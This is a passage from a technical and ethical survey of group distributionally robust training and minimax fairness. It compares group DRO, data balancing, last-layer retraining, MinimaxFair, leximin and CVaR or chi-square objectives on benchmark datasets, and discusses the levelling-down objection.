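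The developer tunes the constant $C$. At $C = 2$, the best value for Waterbirds, the term adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and only 0.03 to the loss of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training therefore keeps reducing the small group's training loss after it has fallen below the other groups' losses. The resulting objective has the same form as Słowik and Bottou's calibrated objective, with $r_g = -C/\sqrt{n_g}$, but here the constants correct for expected overfitting, not for how difficult a group is.

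The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With $C = 4$, the small groups improved further while the large ones got worse.

### Comparison with upweighting

Sagawa and colleagues also tested upweighting, which gives every group equal weight, by drawing training examples from each group equally often. They tuned the penalty strength and stopping point for each method.

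| | Average accuracy: average loss | Upweighting | Group DRO | Worst-group accuracy: average loss | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, upweighting achieved most of the improvement, with 24 of the 28 points on Waterbirds and 36 of the 41 on CelebA. On MultiNLI it did worse than average-loss training, because the model fitted the rare group very closely and the others poorly. Group DRO avoids this by raising a group's weight when its loss is high. It lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points, and how much that matters morally depends on how the errors affect people.

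### Balanced data and a wider search

Later experiments suggest that even less of the improvement comes from the worst-group objective. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared group DRO with several ways of balancing the data. The crudest was subsampling, which discards examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images. Their experiments added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, in which the model must recognise toxic online comments and the misleading cue is a mention of an identity such as a religion or gender.

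For each method they tried 50 random combinations of settings and selected the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set (data held back for such choices). They then reported worst-group accuracy on test data:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Groups drawn equally often | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
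| Groups subsampled | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Group DRO did about as well as subsampling, except on MultiNLI, but took roughly seven times as long per pass through the data. Average-loss training (first row) reached 79.7% on CelebA, 32 points more than in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, and switching from it to group DRO added only 7 points. On Waterbirds, average-loss training scored 22 points more than in the earlier comparison, and group DRO added less than 2. Both teams selected models by worst-group accuracy, but Sagawa and colleagues tried only three penalty strengths per dataset, with the learning rate (the size of each training step) fixed in advance for each. Idrissi and colleagues varied the learning rate separately and found that results were most sensitive to it. Comparisons across laboratories are rough, but limited tuning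 seems to explain much of why average-loss training scored so low in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy is itself a use of maximin. The developer applies it to finished models, much as in the earlier choice among models A to D, without changing the training objective. Balancing, by contrast, is utilitarian in form, since it minimises an average in which every group has equal weight. On the image datasets, selecting models by maximin and weighting groups equally during training together perform nearly as well as group DRO.

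On MultiNLI, the worst-group objective itself makes the difference, beating the best alternative by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that this is because only about 7% of the pairs contain negation words, so a model must learn much more than to ignore that cue. Subsampling removes the cue's predictive value but keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. Group DRO can correct a mild bias without discarding so much data.

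Another advantage of subsampling is that it hardly depends on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only weakly regularised models, worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets fell by 10.3 points for group DRO, 12 for drawing from each group equally often and 1.5 for subsampling. The reason may be the same as in linear classifiers, where training long enough on perfectly separable data produces a boundary that depends only on the examples closest to it. Changing the weights of examples then makes no difference, but removing some of them can move the boundary. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves, for one linear model, that discarding data until the groups are equal in size lowers worst-group error when extreme values are common.

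### Retraining only the last layer

A model can fail on waterbirds on land and still have learned to recognise birds. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) showed this by testing average-loss models on the same birds against a plain grey background. A model with a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary Waterbirds images scored 93.7% on the grey ones. Even a model that had never seen a bird on the wrong background scored 94%, against 38.4% on ordinary images. The models did worse on ordinary images because their last layer, which combines the learned features into an answer, gave too much weight to the background.

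Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, keeps the trained network and replaces only its last layer. The new layer is fitted to a small held-out dataset with equal numbers from each group (133 images per group for Waterbirds). Worst-group accuracy, with the published group DRO result used for comparison in parentheses, was 92.9% (91.4%) on Waterbirds, 88.3% (88.9%) on CelebA, 74.7% (77.7%) on MultiNLI and 70.1% (69.9%) on CivilComments.

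The comparison slightly favours the new method, because it trains on 133 held-out images of waterbirds on land that group DRO uses only for tuning. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the last layer to balanced training data instead, the results fell to 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) also finds that held-out data helps substantially, but leaves the reason open.

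Worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on what the network learned before training on the benchmark. ResNet-50 comes already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Training only a new last layer on Waterbirds then gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%. Without ImageNet, average-loss training on Waterbirds reached 6.9%, and a new last layer raised this only to 53.9%. Prior training matters less on CelebA, which has far more images. The same two steps without ImageNet reached 85.0% there.

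Retraining the last layer can help only if the network has already learned the relevant features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Choosing a model with group labels

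Every result in Idrissi and colleagues' table, including those for average-loss training, depends on group labels in the validation set. When they selected models by average validation accuracy instead, group DRO's mean worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell from 80.5% to 65.6%. Average-loss training with selection by worst-group accuracy reached 73.5%. If a developer can label only a small part of the data, these figures suggest using the labels to select models.

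Model selection is easier on Waterbirds than it would usually be in practice, because its makers balanced the validation set as well as the test set. They warn that a skewed validation set would make tuning noisier. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses a version of the dataset with only 13 waterbirds on land for validation, so a single image changes the measured accuracy on that group by almost 8 points, more than the difference between most of the methods compared above.

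When nobody has labelled the groups, accuracy on the worst class (for example, on all waterbirds regardless of background) may be a workable substitute for worst-group accuracy in selecting models. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on six datasets. On average, models selected this way had worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below that of the best possible choice, compared with 15 points below for models selected by overall accuracy.

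### Other kinds of disadvantage

*Change is Hard* is the broadest test of these methods, with 20 algorithms, 12 datasets and more than 10,000 trained models. Yang and colleagues distinguish four reasons why a model may do badly on a group: the group lacks a cue that the model relies on, its correct answer is rare, the group is rare, or it is missing from the training data. The algorithms consistently helped with misleading cues and rare answers. They made little difference when the group was rare, and did worse than average-loss training when it was missing.

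Two collections of chest X-rays illustrate the difference. In these experiments the algorithms had no group labels, so group DRO treated each diagnosis ("disease" or "no disease") as a group. On CheXpert, where one diagnosis is much rarer than the other, it raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7%. On MIMIC-CXR, where the imbalance is mainly in the attributes of the cases, worst-group accuracy fell from 68.6% to 67.4%.

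Yang and colleagues also show that worst-group accuracy can mislead when it is the only measure. Across models, it tended to rise as worst-case precision fell. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given answer that are correct. A model that reports disease more readily will miss fewer sick patients in the worst-served group, but more of its positive results will be false alarms. Whether patients in that group are better off depends on what happens after a positive result.

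Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark often do badly on another, and that some benchmarks don't meaningfully measure a method's performance. They advise developers to pick the method that does best on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

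Scores for group DRO on the original benchmarks have barely changed since 2019. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy of 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, within a point of the original results. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, left out the standard versions of the benchmarks because established methods now perform alike on them and more tuning brings no improvement. Many experiments still use ResNet-50 and BERT, including those in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025). Yang and colleagues found that image models pretrained on larger and more varied datasets had higher worst-group accuracy, so scores for these older networks are a poor guide to how the newest ones perform.

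Researchers have responded with harder tests. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) includes UrbanCars, where both the background and nearby objects are misleading. Shen and colleagues changed the smallest CelebA group, blond men, so that none wore glasses in the training data and all wore them in the test data. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.2%, although its average accuracy was still 92.7%. The best worst-group accuracy, 82.8%, came from a method that also guards against changes within each group by training on slightly altered examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports similar drops for most methods on Waterbirds when the species in the smallest group change.

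These failures follow from the objective, which allows for changes in the mixture of groups after release but not for changes within each group. The training mixture included no men with glasses. A good worst-group score is therefore only limited evidence that a model will work well for members of a group who differ from those in the training data.

### Groups of people

The groups in MultiNLI and Waterbirds are not groups of people. CelebA does show people, but an error about a man's hair colour hardly disadvantages him. CivilComments and the X-ray collections are more relevant, because a model's errors there could silence a commenter or leave a patient untreated. The benchmarks are good evidence that worst-group training can stop a model from relying on a known cue, but weaker evidence that it helps disadvantaged people, for whom a model may perform poorly for other reasons.

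In *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict star ratings from the text of reviews, treating each person's reviews as a group. On Amazon reviews, models trained to minimize average loss were right 71.9% of the time for reviewers not in the training data, but only 12% for the worst-served of 1,334 reviewers. Chance cannot explain this, because with 75 reviews per person and equal accuracy for everyone, the unluckiest reviewer would score about 55%.

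Group DRO is harder to apply here because the people it should protect are absent from its training groups. The worst-served reviewer in the training data may have little in common with the worst-served reviewer after release. Liu and colleagues had better results when they gave extra weight to several badly served reviewers. They also note that cues such as writing style may appear to some degree in everyone's reviews, so a developer cannot isolate them by sorting examples into groups, as one can with birds and backgrounds.

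## Minimax fairness and the levelling-down problem

Much research on fair machine learning aims for equality between groups. A typical method searches for the most accurate model that has the same error rate for men and women, or for every ethnic group. Minimax fairness instead means making the highest group error as low as possible, whatever gaps remain. Group DRO is one way to train for it. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) compared the two aims in *Minimax Group Fairness* and found a case in which equality left every group worse off.

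### Why no group does better under equal errors

Let $f_E$ be a model with the same error $e$ for every group, and let $f_M$ be a minimax model from the same set of models. Then for every group $g$,

$$L_g(f_M) \;\le\; \max_k L_k(f_M) \;\le\; \max_k L_k(f_E) \;=\; e.$$

The first step holds because no group's error exceeds the maximum. The second holds because no available model has a lower maximum error than $f_M$. So each group does at least as well under the minimax model as under any available model with equal errors. Among the four models introduced earlier, only C has equal errors, at 12% for both groups. The minimax model, D, has errors of 11% and 11.5%.

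The result holds only if both models come from the same set, the comparison uses the same measure of error on the same data, and the equality is exact. If a developer tolerates gaps of up to two points, some group may do up to two points better than under minimax. The result also does not cover average-loss training, which gives the majority an error of only 2% in the example.

Diana and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts which children are at risk of harm at home. Nearly everyone it affects may be disadvantaged. If errors can be equalized only by raising the error for some of these families, equalizing them does not redistribute from the rich to the poor.

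With three or more groups, narrowing the gap can even hurt the worst-off group. Suppose a new model changes three groups' error rates from 10%, 25% and 30% to 20%, 20% and 32%. The largest gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, but the highest error rate rises from 30% to 32%.

### The algorithm and its relaxed version

MinimaxFair, the algorithm of Diana and colleagues, updates the group weights in the same way as group DRO. But it starts the weights at the groups' population shares, and in every round it trains a complete model that minimizes the weighted sum of group errors. The final predictor picks one of the trained models at random. With $K$ groups, its highest expected group error is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum after $\ln K / (2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds. For four groups and a tolerance of one percentage point, that is about 6,900 rounds.

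This guarantee assumes that every round finds the best model for the current weights. Linear regression meets this assumption, but no efficient method meets it for classification errors in general. Diana and colleagues therefore use substitutes such as logistic regression, and call the algorithm a principled heuristic in those cases.

A developer could also train a separate model for each group, which would minimise every group's error independently. But this would not work for overlapping groups, such as those defined by race and sex, and the system would need each person's group as an input when in use, which is illegal in some credit and insurance decisions. MinimaxFair allows groups to overlap and does not need this input once the model is trained.

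The second algorithm, MinimaxFairRelaxed, minimises the overall error while keeping every group's error at or below a limit $\gamma$. In the four-model example, only model D meets a limit of 11.5%. Raising the limit to 12% changes the choice to B and cuts the average error from 11.05% to 6.6%. A developer who accepts half a percentage point more error for the worst group can thus avoid most of the extra error that maximin causes for the other groups.

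This algorithm gives group $k$ the weight $p_k + \lambda_k$, where $p_k is its population share. The extra weight $\lambda_k$ starts at zero, grows while the group's error is above the limit, and shrinks while the error is below it, but never becomes negative. A group that stays within the limit is therefore weighted only by its size, as in average-loss training. The guarantee is much weaker than MinimaxFair's. With four groups and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is about 290,000 rounds, compared with 70 for MinimaxFair.

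Algorithms that enforce equal errors across groups generally need negative weights. A negative weight on a well-served group rewards the model for making mistakes about its members. Minimax training never uses negative weights, so although it may ignore a group's errors, it never rewards the model for the errors themselves.

### Experiments with the two criteria

Diana and colleagues used six datasets, including these five:

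| Dataset | Examples | Groups | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,594 | Race | Violent crime rate of a US community |
| Bike | 8,760 | Season | Hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul |
| COMPAS | 4,904 | Race and sex | Reoffending within two years |
| Marketing | 45,211 | Job | Whether a bank customer takes a term deposit |
| Internet Traffic | 50,790 | Network protocol | Whether a connection is legitimate |

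On the Communities and Crime dataset, average-loss training gave the highest error for communities where Black residents were the largest group and the lowest for those where white residents were. MinimaxFair reduced the highest mean squared error to just under 0.02. Three groups ended up with nearly equal errors, while the error for white communities stayed slightly lower. This pattern is common in minimax solutions. If one group alone had the highest error, shifting towards a model that served it better would usually lower the maximum error until a second group's error was just as high.

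The Bike data are a pure case of levelling down. The equal-error model had higher errors than the minimax model for winter and autumn, and the same errors for spring and summer.

On COMPAS, which consists of arrest data from Broward County, Florida, the minimax model's group errors ranged from about 29.5% to 32.5%, while the equal-error model's were all between 38% and 39%. Even the group that minimax served worst had an error about six points higher under the equal-error model. The proof above shows only that the common error cannot be below 32.5%, so it does not predict a gap this large. Diana and colleagues attribute the gap to the available models, because the only way to raise the better-served groups' errors was to choose a model that was worse for everyone. Both methods used the same simple linear classifier, and a more flexible one might have achieved equality with a smaller increase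 in error.

These COMPAS results are errors on the training data. To measure error on new data, Diana and colleagues used larger datasets and held back a quarter of the examples. On Bike, the error for each of the four seasons was nearly the same on the training data and the new data. On Internet Traffic, the highest group error was 0.22% in training and 0.29% on new data. Simple models with thousands of examples per group are much less prone to overfitting than the image networks discussed earlier.

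The criterion also depends on which errors count. A false positive on COMPAS, meaning a wrong prediction that someone will reoffend, could lead to unjustified imprisonment. But a model can trivially minimise the highest false positive rate by predicting that nobody will reoffend, which brings the rate to zero and the overall error to 44%. When the relaxed algorithm limited every group's false positive rate to 5%, the overall error was 39%. The model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 37% for one group.

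### Minimax models that waste nothing

Minimax alone allows waste, since it ranks C as equal to B. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) also require Pareto efficiency, meaning that no other available model is better for one group and at least as good for all the others. They call this "no unnecessary harm". Their criterion rules out C because it considers only efficient models, from which it selects the one whose worst-off group has the lowest risk.

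Their algorithm looks for suitable group weights. It trains a model on weighted data, checks which groups have a risk at or above the lowest worst-group risk found so far, and shifts weight towards them. As long as every group has a positive weight, the model with the lowest weighted risk must be efficient, because any model that was better for one group and worse for none would have a lower weighted risk.

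Minimising a weighted sum of group errors guarantees Pareto efficiency only if every weight is positive. *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) calls the minimax model the "Rawls classifier" and argues that it is Pareto-efficient because it minimises some weighted sum of group errors, but the paper's definition allows weights of zero. If B and C were the only models, a weight of 0 on the majority and 1 on the minority would give both a score of 12, so C would also minimise the sum. The proof therefore shows only that no other model is better for every group at once.

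Martinez and colleagues tested their method on MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records, by predicting from clinical notes which intensive-care patients would die. They formed eight groups from age, ethnicity and whether the patient died.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Mean of the group accuracies | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 89.5% | 61.9% | 19.0% |
| Groups sampled equally | 79.4% | 77.5% | 66.8% |
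| Minimax Pareto | 76.2% | 78.3% | 72.6% |
| Minimax Pareto, then equalised | 72.4% | 72.3% | 72.0% |

The last row shows the effect of levelling down. Martinez and colleagues prove that a developer who must have equal risks can start with the minimax model and worsen its predictions for the better-served groups. No equal-risk model in the original set is better for any group than the resulting model. Here, the step towards equal accuracy lowered the mean group accuracy by six points without improving accuracy for the worst group. This step also requires knowing each patient's group at the time of prediction, which no hospital could know, because the group depends on whether the patient dies.

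Most of the improvement in the worst group came from sampling the groups equally, as it did on the image datasets. There was so much to gain because predicting death more often helps the groups of patients who die and hurts the groups who survive. *OxonFair* (2024), which presents a fairness toolkit, reports that flexible classifiers are often already the best available for each group when the groups don't depend on the outcome being predicted. In those cases, minimax training gives the same results as average-loss training. Martinez and colleagues' income predictions fit this pattern. When they trained the same kind of model for minimax, with men and women as the groups, accuracy for men, the worse-served group, rose only from 80.5% to 81.0%.

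### The charge of levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fairness methods often achieve equality by making some or all groups worse off. They count a loss as levelling down only if it is not needed to help anyone else.

Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can first reclassify some borderline Black patients from low risk to high risk, which finds more cancers but causes more false alarms. At some point, further changes of this kind would reduce accuracy too much, and a gap remains. The developer can still close it by reclassifying some white patients from high risk to low risk, but then more of their cancers go untreated and no Black patient benefits.

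Developers seldom choose this outcome deliberately. Models can meet a requirement of equal recall (the share of true cases that a model finds) at 90% or at 50%, so developers use accuracy to choose among the models that meet it. Changing the predictions that the model is least sure of reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such predictions. The most accurate of these models therefore raises recall for one group and lowers it for the other.

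Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and saw this pattern with several fairness measures. They acknowledge that the pattern alone does not prove levelling down, because some of the losses might have been necessary for the gains. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) provides stronger evidence, because the methods that equalised error rates in its experiments did so by worsening performance for all groups. Worst-group methods did no better than simple data balancing in the same experiments.

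In philosophy, levelling down is an objection to egalitarianism. If equality is good in itself, then abolishing public housing that only some people have is an improvement in one respect, even though nobody is better off. Many egalitarians reply that they also value welfare, so they can oppose the change overall. Others defend levelling down for its effects. When same-sex couples in Benton County, Oregon, could not marry, the county stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had settled the question. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such tactics can be justified, but doubt that this justification often applies to classifiers. Missing a white patient's cancer does not make a classifier more accurate for Black patients. If follow-up scans are scarce, a place taken from one patient can go to another, but then someone benefits, so the change is not levelling down.

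This charge hardly applies to minimax. Equal-error fairness requires C, the only one of the four models that satisfies it. Minimax requires D, and if D were unavailable, it would permit C but not rank it above B. Mittelstadt and colleagues themselves list maximin among the alternatives to strict egalitarianism, since it tolerates inequalities that benefit the disadvantaged. In practice, even a tiny positive weight on the majority makes training favour B over C. The earlier objection to moving from B to D concerns the size of the majority's loss rather than levelling down, because that move helps the minority.

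Several approaches exclude levelling down altogether. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) lets the developer choose a fairness measure but considers only efficient models, so a developer who wants small gaps cannot get them by harming some groups without helping any. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests combining equality with a minimum level for each group. Mittelstadt and colleagues replace the equality target with a minimum rate that every group must reach, such as 80% recall. On census data, raising the minimum share of favourable predictions first brought women's share up to men's, and after that both rose together. This reduced accuracy more than ordinary equalisation did. As with false positives, the requirement becomes absurd at its limit, because a model that gives everyone a favourable prediction satisfies it perfectly, so someone has to decide what minimum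 is enough.

### Leximin and estimation error

Pareto efficiency settles the choice between B and C but can leave other choices undecided. Suppose three equally large groups have errors of 12%, 11% and 1% under model E, and 12%, 9% and 6% under model F. Both models are Pareto efficient, and minimax ranks them equally. Breaking the tie by average error, as the relaxed algorithm does, selects E. Leximin selects F because its second-highest error is lower.

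Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) ask in *Lexicographically Fair Learning* why a developer should stop favouring the disadvantaged after minimising the error of just one group. Their criterion applies leximin to group errors and first holds the highest error at its lowest possible value, $\gamma_1$.

This definition breaks down when the errors are estimates. Consider a developer who can use model G, model H or a random mixture of the two:

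| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| H | 50.2% | 0% | 50% |
| Half G, half H | 50.1% | 25% | 25% |

Exact leximin selects G, since any use of H raises the highest error above 50%. But if the developer estimates $\gamma_1$ at 50.1%, the half-and-half mixture becomes acceptable, and leximin prefers it because it cuts the second-highest error from 50% to 25%. A mistake of 0.1 percentage points has then moved 25 points of error from group 2 to group 3. Mistakes of this size are unavoidable, because even with 250,000 examples from group 1, the standard error of its estimated error rate would be 0.1 points.

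Letting each error on the ranked list exceed its exact leximin value by a small tolerance does not solve the problem here, because the lowest error in the mixture is 25% and the exact value is 0%. So a model that satisfies leximin on the training data could be far from satisfying it for the population.

Diana and colleagues relax the definition in another way. A model qualifies if, for some set of small allowances, one for each step, each of its errors is close to the lowest that the earlier steps permit. G qualifies with allowances of zero, and the mixture with an allowance of 0.1 points at the first step. The relaxed criterion is stable, but it no longer determines whether group 2 or group 3 should bear the 25 points.

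The instability comes from giving the worst-off absolute priority, so that a trivial difference for group 1 outweighs any difference for the others. A prioritarian who adds up squared errors would score G at 5,000 and the mixture at about 3,760 (lower is better). Changing group 1's error by a tenth of a point changes these scores by about 10.

Limits on the second-highest error also make optimisation difficult, because they are not convex. If two models have errors of (50%, 0%) and (0%, 50%) on two groups, each has a second-highest error of zero, but an equal mixture has one of 25%. Diana and colleagues solve this by limiting sums of errors instead. They first minimise the highest error, then the largest sum of any two groups' errors, then of any three. With the highest error already fixed, minimising the largest two-group sum also minimises the second-highest error. Although there are very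 many such sums, the algorithm can find the largest just by sorting the groups by error.

They prove that the number of rounds this takes grows only polynomially, but the bound for classification is about 370 billion rounds for the first step alone with 1,000 examples, a smallest group of 100 and a tolerance of 0.1. They also prove that the relaxed criterion carries over to new data if every group's error does. When training errors are within one point of the true errors, the tolerance on the sums grows by two points for each step, or six points for three groups.

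Leximin can rank groups by measures other than error. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) uses it to break ties between models by comparing each group's relative improvement. A group with a high error may then have no special claim to priority if it has already improved more than the others.

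## Protecting groups that are not labelled

Group DRO and minimax training need a group label for every training example, but these labels are often missing. A speech-recognition service may not ask users about their accents, privacy law may stop a lender from recording ethnicity, and a model may fail a group that nobody thought to list. A developer can still protect such groups by training on the cases the model serves worst. If the average loss is low among the worst-served tenth of cases, the average loss is also low in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population.

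### The worst-served fraction

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the mean loss among the worst-served fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, use the formula

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) \;=\; \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(\theta;z)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The best threshold $\eta$ is the loss that separates the worst-served fraction from everyone else.

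CVaR limits the average loss of every group with a share $p_g \ge \alpha$, because for any $\eta$

$$\begin{aligned} L_g &\le \eta + \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+ \mid g\big] \\ &\le \eta + \frac{1}{p_g}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big] \;\le\; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]. \end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because a loss never exceeds $\eta + (\ell-\eta)_+$. The second holds because the group's excess losses are only part of the population's. Choosing the $\eta$ that minimises the last expression gives $L_g \le \text{CVaR}_\alpha$. The developer needs to know a lower limit on the group's size but not who belongs to it.

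Suppose eight users have a loss of 0.1, one has 0.9 and one has 1.1. The mean is 0.28, but the worst-served fifth has an average loss of 1.0. The formula gives the same value. With $\eta = 0.5$, the excess losses are 0.4 and 0.6, their mean over all ten users is 0.1, and $0.5 + 5 \times 0.1 = 1.0$. The ten users form 1,013 possible groups of two or more, and none has an average loss above 1.0. This limit does not apply to the user with a loss of 1.1 alone, since one user is only a tenth of the population.

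CVaR is also a form of DRO, in which the set $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution that gives no case more than $1/\alpha$ times its usual weight. It belongs to a wider family of objectives that lie between the average ($\alpha = 1$) and the single worst case.

### Chi-square balls

Hashimoto and colleagues chose a different set of distributions. They measure how far a distribution $Q$ is from the data distribution $P$ by the chi-square divergence,

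$$D_{\chi^2}(Q \,\|\, P) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_P\left[\Big(\frac{dQ}{dP}-1\Big)^2\right],$$

where $dQ/dP$ is the factor by which $Q$ changes a case's weight. The set, called a ball, contains every $Q$ with a divergence of at most $r$. If the smallest group has a share of $\alpha_{\min}$, they set $r = (1/\alpha_{\min} - 1)^2$, which is 16 for a share of 20% and 361 for a share of 5%. The ball then includes each group's own distribution, so the highest expected loss over the ball is at least as high as any group's loss.

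Zhai and colleagues show that this bound is never lower than CVaR. In the ten-user example, a radius of 16 lets the adversary put all the weight on the user with a loss of 1.1, which makes the bound 1.1 instead of 1.0. The radius is larger than it needs to be. In a group with share $\alpha$, no case has more than $1/\alpha$ times its usual weight, so the group's divergence is at most $1/\alpha - 1$. With a radius of 4, the bound in the example would be about 1.01.

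For training, it is easier to work with an equivalent (dual) form of the highest expected loss:

$$\min_{\eta}\Big\{C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(\theta;z)-\eta)_+^2\big]} + \eta\Big\}, \qquad C = \sqrt{1 + (1/\alpha_{\min}-1)^2}.$$

This is the constant in Zhai and colleagues' version. Hashimoto and colleagues give a larger one, which makes the bound looser but still valid. The developer fixes $\eta$ and runs ordinary gradient descent on the mean of $(\ell-\eta)_+^2$. This ignores cases with losses below $\eta$ and weights the others in proportion to how far their losses exceed it. With $\eta = 0.5$, the user with a loss of 1.1 gets 1.5 times the weight of the user with a loss of 0.9, whereas CVaR weights them equally. The developer can tune $\eta$ like any other setting or, if the loss is convex, find the best value by binary search.

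### Users who leave

The purpose of this method was to stop a feedback loop in which badly served users leave and their group then counts for even less when the developer retrains the model. Hashimoto and colleagues suppose that a group with $\lambda_k$ users and average loss $L_k$ will have

$$\lambda_k\,\nu(L_k) + b_k$$

users in the next round, where $\nu(L_k)$ is the share who stay and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers.

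Under average-loss training, even equal treatment can be unstable. In one of their examples, a model predicts a single number for two groups whose true values are −1 and 1. The loss is the squared error, and a share $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of each group's users stays. With 100 users in each group, the best prediction is 0, which serves both groups equally well. With 101 and 99, the best prediction moves slightly towards the larger group, so a larger share of its members stays. Equal numbers of newcomers then join each group, but the gap in group size still grows from 2 users to 2.2, and it widens further in later rounds.

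The simulation mentioned at the start, in which a minority almost vanished from the data, works the same way. The best linear classifier for one group was right only half the time for the other. Under average-loss training, the minority's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs. Chi-square training with $\alpha_{\min} = 0.2$ kept the minority's accuracy at about 80%, and at 75% even when the minority made up 1% of the data. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that no group's share will fall below $\alpha_{\min}$ if the robust loss stays low enough in every round, but they acknowledge that this condition is hard to verify in practice.

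They also tested the method with people, using a system that suggests the next word as someone types. They used 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and varied the African-American share over five values from 10% to 90%. For each share, they trained one simple next-word model on average loss and another on the chi-square objective. They then recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one of the ten models. Fifty workers tried each combination of dialect and model, for a total of 1,000. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and answered whether they would keep using the system.

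Hashimoto and colleagues used these answers to simulate how the user base would change. Chi-square training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, and slightly lowered both for the majority. This is encouraging, but nobody observed real users leaving, and the workers were retyping a dialect they may not have spoken themselves. The workers' comments suggest that they valued correct suggestions for slang more than for common words, so satisfaction did not track the training loss exactly.

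### When the worst-served cases are not the group

The bound is tight if everyone in the worst-off group has the same high loss. It can be very loose if the highest losses fall on people outside that group. Suppose that ten of 100 users belong to a minority and each have a loss of 0.5. Of the other 90, ten have a loss of 2.0 and 80 have a loss of 0.1. The minority is the worse-off group, since the majority's average loss is 0.31, but the ten users with the highest losses all belong to the majority. CVaR at 10% is therefore 2.0, four times the minority's loss, and training on it gives the minority no weight.

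Whether this is a failure depends on who has the moral claim. If priority belongs to the worst-off individuals, the ten majority members with a loss of 2.0 should come first. But a developer who wants to correct a disadvantage shared by a group would help the wrong people. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore consider their approach unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, where the minority the method finds may differ from groups known to suffer from historical bias.

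The problem gets worse as the protected share gets smaller, because the ball grows and includes more distributions unrelated to any real group. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) makes this objection to balls based on another divergence, Kullback–Leibler, because those balls include distributions that change what a group's members are like as well as how common the group is. The worst-case loss over the ball may then reveal little about performance when demographics change.

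### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

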